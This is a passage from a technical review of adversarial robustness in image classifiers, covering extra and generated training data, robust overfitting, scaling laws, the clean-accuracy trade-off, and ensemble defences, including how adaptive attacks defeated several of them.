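Comparisons within a single paper are more informative. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes with and without extra photographs.

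| Change | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, no extra photographs (34-20 to 70-16) | 85.64% → 85.29% | 56.82% → 57.14% |
| Larger network, with extra photographs (28-10 to 70-16) | 89.48% → 91.10% | 62.76% → 65.87% |
| Extra photographs, same 70-16 network | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |

The extra photographs added 8.7 points of robust accuracy. Enlarging the network added 3.1 points when the extra photographs were used, but only 0.3 when they weren't. However, the test without them also started from a larger network.

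Better training methods alone have raised robust accuracy much less. Without extra photographs or generated images, the best network on the leaderboard reaches 58.09%, five points above the 2019 TRADES result.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of data most cleanly, by training the same transformer for the same number of epochs and varying only the share of generated images in the training data. They measured robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack.

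| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The gain of 17 points is probably larger than a WideResNet would show, because transformers overfit easily on small datasets. With the generated images, a larger network and longer training also helped. The baseline transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, a larger one scored 72.17%, and the original trained for three times as long scored 72.52%. The 74.97% result came from training the larger network for five times as long as the baseline. The researchers also used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, but it raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

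### Robust overfitting

More images help so much partly because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss continues to improve. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs. The network's error on test images under ten-step PGD rose from 43.2% shortly after the first reduction to 51.4% at the end of training, so the additional epochs lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in an 18-layer network trained with ten steps of PGD and tested with twenty.

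*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that clean accuracy stays stable during this decline. A developer who watches only training loss and clean accuracy would therefore miss it. The network keeps improving against many-step attacks on its training images, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, but the improvement doesn't carry over to new images.

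The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Wu and colleagues report that the developers of the 2023 network in the leaderboard table set aside 1,024 training images and ran 40-step PGD on them after every epoch. Early stopping avoids the damage but gives up whatever the network might have learned from longer training.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and updates it after every training step:

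θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.995, a common setting, the copy mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The developer uses it as the final network because averaging smooths out the swings between updates.

Adversarial weight perturbation trains a classifier against small changes to its weights as well as to its images. At each update, the method generates adversarial images, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, and computes the gradient at the shifted weights. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, and such weights tend to work better on new images.

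*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares these remedies on an 18-layer network. Weight averaging has 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack, while adversarial weight perturbation has 81.11% and 50.09%. Some of the figures come from other papers, so the 0.2-point difference in robustness means little. Weight averaging seems the better first choice because it has higher clean accuracy, needs less computation and is simpler.

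On the leaderboard, such remedies appear to matter less when data is plentiful. Without extra photographs, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with adversarial weight perturbation has 56.17% robust accuracy, 3.1 points more than the TRADES network of the same size. With extra photographs, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way has 60.04%, only 0.5 points more than the 2019 network trained on unlabelled photographs, and its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower.

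### Why generated images help

The extra images can come from a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. The model can learn from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images and then produce millions of new labelled ones. Huang and colleagues call this generated data arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping, but tested the final weights, even after 10,000 epochs, and still found that longer training helped.

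Generated images add a surprising amount of robust accuracy, given that they derive from the same 50,000 photographs. One explanation is that better generators produce more realistic images. In 2021, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million generated images reached 63.38% robust accuracy. In 2023, the same architecture reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better diffusion model, though other training settings may also have differed. Huang and colleagues doubt that realism is the main factor, citing earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which might itself make training more effective.

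As the diffusion model removes noise from an image, its inner layers compute features that are already somewhat robust. Huang and colleagues also use these features to train the classifier. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's features for an attacked image toward the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

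| Network and generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, none | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| Transformer, 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

The benefit is largest without generated images, so the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap. But the benefit also depends on the diffusion model's features. With 1 million generated images, the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, and robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, lower than without the additional term.

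### Scaling laws

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far more data and larger networks can raise robust accuracy. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, mostly by changing how many steps the diffusion model took, and measured it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the statistics match.

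They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their fitted constants, it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term is a floor that neither can lower, but better images can. L is the TRADES loss, so it reflects both clean and attacked images. A separate fit converts it to accuracy under a 40-step attack:

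robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496L

The network that reached 73.71% had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the best of the generators, the three terms are about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695 and give a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%. The 40-step attack usually leaves accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does, so the prediction is roughly a point too low. That is a good match, especially since the training images also included real photographs and images from other generators.

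Doubling both the network and the dataset would need about four times the computation and, by the same formula, add only 1.5 points. Accuracy would level off at about 84% with unlimited size and data but the same image quality, and at about 90% if the images were also perfect (an FID of zero). Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which their small study also puts near 90%, would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. They equate this to 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

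These limits are much less certain than the predictions for existing networks. The best network took slightly more than 10^21 operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. A more complicated formula by the same researchers fits their worst images better and has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48. The same conversion to accuracy then gives a limit of about 87%.

The constants also apply only to WideResNets. For a WideResNet as large as Wu and colleagues' best transformer, trained for as long on images of the same quality, the formula gives about 73%, or 72% under AutoAttack. The transformer reached 74.97%, even though the estimate favours the WideResNet by counting every repeated image as new. The scaling laws are therefore a good reason not to rely on size alone, but they don't limit what other architectures can do.

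The 2023 network had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-weight network on more images and reached 71.59%. Their network also takes less than a third of the computation to run. They estimate that halving a network from its optimal size requires only about 10% more training computation for the same result, so a developer who expects heavy use may be better off with a network smaller than the optimum.

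### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely state how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* tries to supply that figure for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. For each model, it looks up a published clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, or of a related architecture if no such figure exists. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

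| Leaderboard | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.59 (96 models) | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −3.50 (20 models) | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −17.47 (38 models) | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.52 (30 models) | −8.52 (30 models) |

On CIFAR-10, a typical classifier with ordinary training misclassifies about 4% of clean images, while a typical one trained for ℓ∞ robustness misclassifies about 12%. This gap agrees with a controlled experiment by Mądry and colleagues, in which a wide network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy when they switched from ordinary to PGD training.

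Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate. For example, *VanillaBench* compares the WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 at 95.34%, which is lower than the 96.0% it lists for the WideResNet-28-10. An ordinary 70-16 network would probably be more accurate than the 40-8, so the comparison likely understates the loss for some of the best robust networks. The CIFAR-100 average is the least reliable, since only 10 of its 38 matches are exact and those 10 give a much smaller gap.

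Exact matches don't guarantee a fair comparison either. The ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes, although improved weights exist for some of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10, many robust networks trained on millions of additional images, while their ordinary counterparts did not. The extra images raise clean accuracy, which hides part of the loss from adversarial training. To measure that loss properly, a developer would have to train the same network on the same images with and without attacks.

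### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued from a theoretical analysis that the trade-off between robust and ordinary accuracy is inherent, not merely a result of poor training. An invented example shows how this could happen.

Suppose each input has one strong feature, worth +1 or −1, that indicates the correct class 90% of the time. It also has 100 faint features, each averaging +0.3 for class A and −0.3 for class B, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The average of the faint features indicates the correct class 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier should rely on them. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every faint feature's average from +0.3 to −0.3, which makes class A's faint features look exactly like class B's. The same attack can't change the strong feature's sign.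 A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the faint features and accept 90% accuracy, with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the attack leaves no usable information in the faint features.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, split the error under attack into the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong and the share that it gets right until an attacker changes them. Moving the boundary between classes away from some images reduces the second share, but it can put other images on the wrong side and increase the first.

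Between the first and last rows of the leaderboard table, the error on clean images fell from 12.9% to 6.3%, and the additional error under attack fell from 43.1% to 20.0%. In the experiments with extra data, adding photographs and generated images also raised both clean and robust accuracy. This shows that much of the early loss of accuracy came from a lack of data, but it doesn't prove that enough data would remove the trade-off. Better data can improve the best available combinations of clean and robust accuracy while still leaving a choice between them.

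Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the training method. When Wu and colleagues trained their transformer with TRADES, lowering β, the weight on consistent predictions, from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 95.21% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.22%.

*Robust Alignment* attributes the trade-off largely to how adversarial training treats images near a boundary between classes. Wang and colleagues identified the training images that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could push across a boundary. Training with weaker attacks on those images hardly affected robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy, whereas weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

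The method uses weaker attacks near the decision boundary. It also encourages predictions to change smoothly, by pushing the output for a blend of two attacked versions of an image toward the same blend of the outputs for the unattacked versions. On CIFAR-10, the method raised an 18-layer network's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. But *VanillaBench* lists 93.02% for the same architecture after ordinary training, so the method recovered less than one of the roughly ten percentage points of clean accuracy lost.

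The diffusion features of Huang and colleagues are stronger evidence that ordinary adversarial training sacrifices more accuracy than it has to, because they added 4.6 points of clean accuracy without any generated images. Still, every method here has lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifiers. The best transformer reaches 95.76%, which is above the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 but below the 99.50% of the best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench*. Part of the trade-off may well be inherent at a budget of 8/255, but the gap in any one network is poor evidence of how large that part is.

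## Using several models in training and in prediction

Researchers use "ensemble" for three practices: training one model on adversarial examples made against other models, combining the predictions of several models, and combining several processed views of one input. In each case, the defender hopes that an attack that works on one model or view will fail on the others. This is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know about the ensemble, but an attacker who does can usually attack all of its parts at once.

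### Training on examples made against other models

Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training in 2017 to stop the gradient masking that one-step training causes, since a network can't weaken examples made on other models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several ordinary networks and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, pick a source at random: either the network in training or one of the frozen networks.
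3. Replace half the images in the batch with one-step adversarial examples made on the source.
4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.

Because the other networks are frozen, the defender can compute their gradients for the whole training set once and reuse them. With two frozen networks, only about every third batch needs a new attack. Training takes more epochs, though. An Inception v3 network needed 280, partly because the batches were smaller, compared with 187 for the version that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on its own adversarial examples.

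The researchers tested the method on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. For the black-box test, they made adversarial examples on three networks not used in training, and on all three together. The last column gives the highest error from these 20 transferred attacks.

| Network | Source of training examples | Clean error | One-step white-box error | Highest transferred error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
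| Inception v3 | none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | itself and two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | itself and two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

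Using frozen networks cut the highest error on transferred examples by about seven percentage points for both architectures. Adding a third frozen network helped by only 0.6 points, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from making the examples on a different network, and much less from using a variety of networks.

White-box error rose partly because the networks saw fewer of their own adversarial examples in training, and partly because their gradients became more useful to an attacker. The Inception v3 trained only on its own adversarial examples made many more errors on transferred examples than on white-box ones, a sign of gradient masking. When three frozen networks were used in training, the white-box attack was again the stronger one, as it should be.

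The method doesn't protect against a capable white-box attacker. Tramèr and colleagues report that many-step attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, succeeded about as often against a network trained this way as against one trained only on its own adversarial examples. They also warn that an attacker who can query a model for its probabilities can estimate its gradients. Their theoretical guarantee covers only transferred attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

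A public competition in 2017 tested the Inception-ResNet against other people's attacks. It came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under attack and 97.9% on the clean images, which the organisers had chosen to be easy to classify. The researchers then released the network, so later attackers had full access to it. The final winner, a different defence, also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to as little as 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network.

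The second-place entry put random resizing and padding in front of the same network. Athalye and colleagues later defeated the resizing and padding completely with an adaptive attack, so a good competition result was weak evidence of white-box robustness.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that three models each misclassify 30% of attacked images, and the defender takes a majority vote. Counting the vote as wrong whenever at least two models are wrong, independent errors give an error rate of

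0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 21.6%

The result depends heavily on how the errors overlap.

| Overlap between the three models' errors | Error of the vote |
|---|---|
| No two models are ever wrong on the same image | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 21.6% |
| All three models are wrong on the same images | 30% |
| Whenever one model is wrong, exactly one other is too | 45% |

In the last case, the models make 90 errors in total on 100 images, which is enough for two errors on each of 45 images. A vote can therefore be less accurate than any of the models in it.

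Adversarial examples transfer between models, so the models' errors overlap. An attacker who can see all three models can do even better by searching for a single change that fools two of them at once. The 45% limit still holds in that case, but only if 30% is each model's true adversarial error rate. The true rate for ordinary networks is close to 100%, so the limit does not apply to them.

Many ensembles average the models' probabilities instead of counting votes, so one very confident model can outweigh the others. Suppose two models give the correct class a probability of 0.6 and a third gives it 0. The average is 0.4. If the remaining probability all goes to one wrong class, that class averages 0.6 and wins, although two of the three models were right. *MORA* (2022) presents an attack that exploits such weaknesses by changing each model's weight during the search. It can fool an ensemble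 while most of the models still give the correct answer.

### One ensemble or one larger network

A second network doubles the computation needed for prediction, so the right comparison is with a single network of twice the size. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Strength in Numbers*, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their basic model was a WideResNet-28-10, and their ensembles averaged the probabilities of two or four copies trained from different random weights.

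They trained one pair of networks jointly. At each update, they ran a seven-step attack on the pair's averaged output, then updated both networks to lower the loss of that average on clean and attacked images. They trained the networks in another pair separately, each against attacks on itself, and averaged their outputs only at test time. The transferred examples in the table came from two ordinary networks.

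| Model | Relative size | Clean | Transferred attack | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1 | 95% | 26% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2 | 95% | 22% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 2 | 85% | 84% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | 2 | not reported | not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 2 | 87% | 85% | 52% |

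Averaging two ordinary networks gave no robustness, and averaging two separately trained robust networks did no better than widening one of them. Only joint training beat the wider network, by five points under attack and two on clean images.

The jointly trained networks are less accurate individually than as an ensemble. When the researchers attacked each member of a four-network ensemble separately, robust accuracy ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%, and clean accuracy from 49.0% to 79.1%. The whole ensemble had 87.6% clean accuracy and 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack they found. The members had apparently specialized in different parts of the task, so the ensemble behaves more like one network with four branches than like four independent classifiers voting. Doubling the ensemble from two networks to four did not improve accuracy under 20-step PGD, where both scored 52%.

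The five-point advantage over the wider network is encouraging but not certain. The strongest attack was run only on the four-network ensemble and its members, and AutoAttack didn't yet exist. <br>

In the table, the jointly trained pair kept 85% accuracy on transferred examples but only 52% when PGD attacked the pair itself. Mani, in *On Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, reports accuracies between 89.31% and 96.24% for an ensemble of adversarially retrained networks on CIFAR-10 under six attacks: FGSM, two multi-step versions of it, DeepFool and two versions of Carlini–Wagner. Accuracy was highest under DeepFool.

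Mani describes the attacks as targeting a ResNet, a single image classifier, and the adversarial examples seem to have been transferred from it to the ensemble. Attacks on the ensemble's combined output would very probably give much lower figures, since even the best CIFAR-10 networks are far below 89% under AutoAttack. The high score under DeepFool also fits this reading, because DeepFool makes minimal changes to images, and a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the changed images correctly. The figures therefore help judge resistance to an attacker who knows only one network, but they don't measure white-box robustness.

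### Making the models differ

A natural remedy for shared weaknesses is to train the models to have different ones. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains every model to favour the correct class but rewards the ensemble when its members spread the remaining probability differently across the wrong classes. For a picture of a cat, one model might rank "dog" second and another "frog". An attacker then has no obvious wrong class to push all the models towards.

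ADP's developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. When Tramèr and colleagues re-examined it in their 2020 work on adaptive attacks, they saw nothing in the method that should mask gradients. They suspected that the original attacks, which took only ten steps of a tenth of the budget, had stopped too early. Accuracy fell as they improved the search:

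| Attack on ADP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several more attempts with the boundary attack | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original image and moves towards the original along the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications. It helped because it searches differently from PGD. The original evaluation had used several attacks, but three of them were so similar that they failed for the same reason.

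EMPIR, one of two other ensembles in the same work, tries to create diversity by taking a majority vote among one ordinary network and two networks that store their weights and internal values with only two or four bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. The average doesn't match the vote exactly, but this attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. EMPIR's developers had reported 13.5% at 0.1, a budget about three times as large, so their attack had missed many adversarial examples.

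The third ensemble gives every class a code of zeros and ones and trains one network to predict each digit. The predicted class is the one whose code best matches the outputs, so a few wrong digits should not change the prediction. Its developers reported 57% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but also nearly 40% at 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image grey. The second result was a sign of gradient masking, caused by a chain of logarithms and other functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these functions from the attack, changing its loss and targeting every wrong class from five starting points reduced accuracy to under 5%.

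DVERGE targets transfer more directly by training each model to resist inputs that exploit the other models' weaknesses. The original experiments included the following results for ensembles of eight small networks on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255).

| Training | Clean | Transferred attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
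| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training of the whole ensemble | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

DVERGE greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial examples from outside networks, but an attacker with full access could still make the ensemble misclassify most images. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered accuracy under white-box attack by 8.1 points. Diversity and robustness must share the same limited capacity, so a defender who expects white-box attacks would do better with adversarial training alone.

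*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) proposes iGAT, a method for improving existing ensembles. iGAT attacks the whole ensemble, then uses each adversarial example to train just one member. Members that already give the correct class a higher probability are more likely to receive the example. In an ensemble of eight, the member with the highest probability gets it about half the time and the next about a quarter of the time. iGAT also penalises the most confident wrong prediction by any member whenever the ensemble as a whole is wrong.

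The effect varied widely between ensembles. These are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, for eight small networks with averaged probabilities. Two further ensemble defences are CLDL, which encourages diversity in the members' predictions and gradients, and SoE, which selects the most confident member for each input.

| Ensemble on CIFAR-10 | Before iGAT | After iGAT |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.53% | 40.36% |
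| DVERGE | 39.20% | 39.48% |
| CLDL | 37.04% | 37.14% |
| SoE | 32.68% | 34.50% |

The abstract's "up to 17%" is a relative gain. ADP's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 39.63% to 46.27%, or 6.6 percentage points, and the gain under AutoAttack was smaller. On CIFAR-100, iGAT lowered CLDL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.52% to 14.36%.

Deng and Mu's comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, plain adversarial training of the whole ensemble. In the DVERGE experiments, that baseline kept 48.9% accuracy under attack with the same number and type of networks, although the attack was different and clean accuracy was lower. It is therefore unclear whether iGAT improves on this baseline or mainly helps ensembles that were less robust to begin with.

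The way an ensemble combines its outputs can matter more than how it was trained. Deng and Mu also tested a rule that takes the highest probability any member gives to each class, so an attacker needs to make only one member very confident in a wrong answer. With this rule, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 36.76% to 9.26% for an ensemble called GAL and from 37.04% to 15.30% for CLDL.

### Combining weak defences

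Some defenders combine different defences instead of similar networks, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested three such combinations with attacks designed for them. They measured the average ℓ2 change an attacker needed. By this measure, a useful combination should require a much larger change than its strongest part does alone.

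Feature squeezing compares a classifier's outputs for the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version. It rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, while smoothing should remove large changes to a few. The attack nevertheless succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST, it needed an average change of 4.76 to defeat the combination, 23% more than the 3.86 needed against colour reduction alone.

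On CIFAR-10, the combination appeared easier to fool than colour reduction alone, with average changes of 0.601 and 0.945 respectively. An image that fools the combination will usually fool colour reduction too, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably hadn't found the smallest changes. Small differences between such averages are therefore not very informative.

A second defence combined a general MNIST classifier with specialists trained on subsets of the digits. Disagreement among them was supposed to lower the ensemble's confidence and reveal an attack. He and colleagues found images on which the general classifier and every relevant specialist confidently agreed on the same wrong digit. The changes needed to produce these images were only 6% larger than those needed for high-confidence attacks on a single classifier.

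The third combination rejected a CIFAR-10 image if any of three independently developed detectors flagged it. The average change needed rose from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18. That is an increase of 60%, but the changes were still invisible. Transfer between the detectors helps to explain the weak result. Examples designed to evade one detector also evaded the others at these rates:

| Examples designed to evade | Gong detector | Metzen detector | Feinman detector |
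|---|---|---|---|
| Gong detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The detectors' weaknesses were related. An attacker who evaded the Metzen detector also evaded the Feinman detector in 92% of cases, so adding the Feinman detector contributed very little.

### Several views of one image

A defender can also create an ensemble from one network by giving it several versions of the same image. The test by Lin and colleagues does this on a small scale by comparing outputs with and without noise. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the versions again and stacks them into a single input. Classifiers attached to several layers of the network each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions.

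CrossMax is designed to stop one layer from dominating. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any layer gives that class from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes a score near the middle of that class's scores instead of their average.

In an invented example with three layers and two classes, an attack has made the first layer extremely confident in the wrong class, "dog".

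| Layer | Original scores (cat, dog) | After the subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 50 | −50, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 1 | 0, −3 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 0, −2 |

Averaging the original scores gives 2.3 for "cat" and 17.3 for "dog", so the ensemble answers "dog" and the attack succeeds. After the subtractions, the second-highest scores are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax correctly answers "cat".

The defence needed no adversarial training, had high clean accuracy and seemed robust under AutoAttack. When an attacker changed a blank image without limit to get it classified as a "cat", cat-like features appeared, as often happens with robust networks. But the same rule that limits one layer's influence also makes the gradient less useful for finding attacks. The output for each class depends on whichever layer is in the chosen position, and the gradient carries no information about the others until the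 order changes.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a version of the network that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then transferred the adversarial examples to the real defence. They averaged gradients over many random draws to deal with the noise. They tested the attack on 100 test images, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

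| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD transferred from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a separate APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

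The last CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 100 images, so its sampling margin is about six points either way, far too small to explain the gap between that figure and the original claim. The test doesn't cover a version combined with adversarial training, because the developers hadn't released it.

A simple check would have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack used in the original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

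The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own evaluation was also wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the allowed budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program, which is good practice for any attack.

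### Choosing a model at random

A randomised ensemble picks a member at random for each prediction, so an attacker who computes several gradients gets them from different networks. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built three such ensembles on CIFAR-10. Each contained two different convolutional networks and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained at the same budget. They tested the ensembles on 500 images with a budget of 8/255.

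| Training budget | Members attacked separately, average under PGD | Ensemble under PGD | Ensemble under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Under PGD, all three ensembles scored about 65%, whether or not their members were fairly robust. Under the version of AutoAttack for random defences, which averages its gradients over many draws, each ensemble scored slightly below the average of its members, so the apparent gain under PGD came from disrupting the attack.

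Randomness can also weaken attacks that don't use gradients. When the model is chosen at random, the output varies even if the input doesn't, so it is hard to identify which of Square Attack's changes helped. Square Attack reduced a single ordinary 18-layer network to 1% accuracy but left a random ensemble of three at 76%. Plain PGD, which does use gradients, reduced the same ensemble to 2%. The three networks shared an architecture, so an example that fooled one usually fooled the others.

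A defence that masks gradients and behaves randomly can therefore escape both kinds of attack. Boytsov and colleagues put a small image-cleaning network in front of each classifier and trained it very briefly, so that it hardly changed the image but made the gradients misleading. A random ensemble of these models, whose classifiers had been adversarially trained at 2/255, scored 90.8% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without the cleaning networks reduced the score to 18.2%.

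### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

The most successful combinations on the RobustBench leaderboard pair two networks with different strengths. MixedNUTS, which ranks sixth for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, combines an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 and needs no further training of either network.

MixedNUTS works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. It reshapes the robust network's scores to increase this difference, then takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities. An invented example with a weight of 0.7 on the robust network shows how the average can serve both purposes.

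| Situation | Robust network: correct, wrong class | Ordinary network: correct, wrong class | Weighted average: correct, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult clean image | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.58, 0.32 |
| Attacked image | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.56, 0.37 |

The robust network is slightly wrong on the clean image, and the ordinary network corrects it. On the attacked image, the ordinary network is completely wrong, but the robust network is confident enough to outweigh it. An attacker must therefore lower the robust network's confidence but need not make its answer wrong, so mixing usually reduces robustness somewhat.

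| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing, which adds a trained mixing network | 95.23% | 68.06% |

Compared with the single network, MixedNUTS makes 29% fewer errors on clean images and loses one point of robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was measured with an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which gave a result only 0.37 points lower than standard AutoAttack. This is much better evidence of robustness than a standard test alone, and the robustness is known to come from the adversarially trained member.

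### When an ensemble is worth its cost

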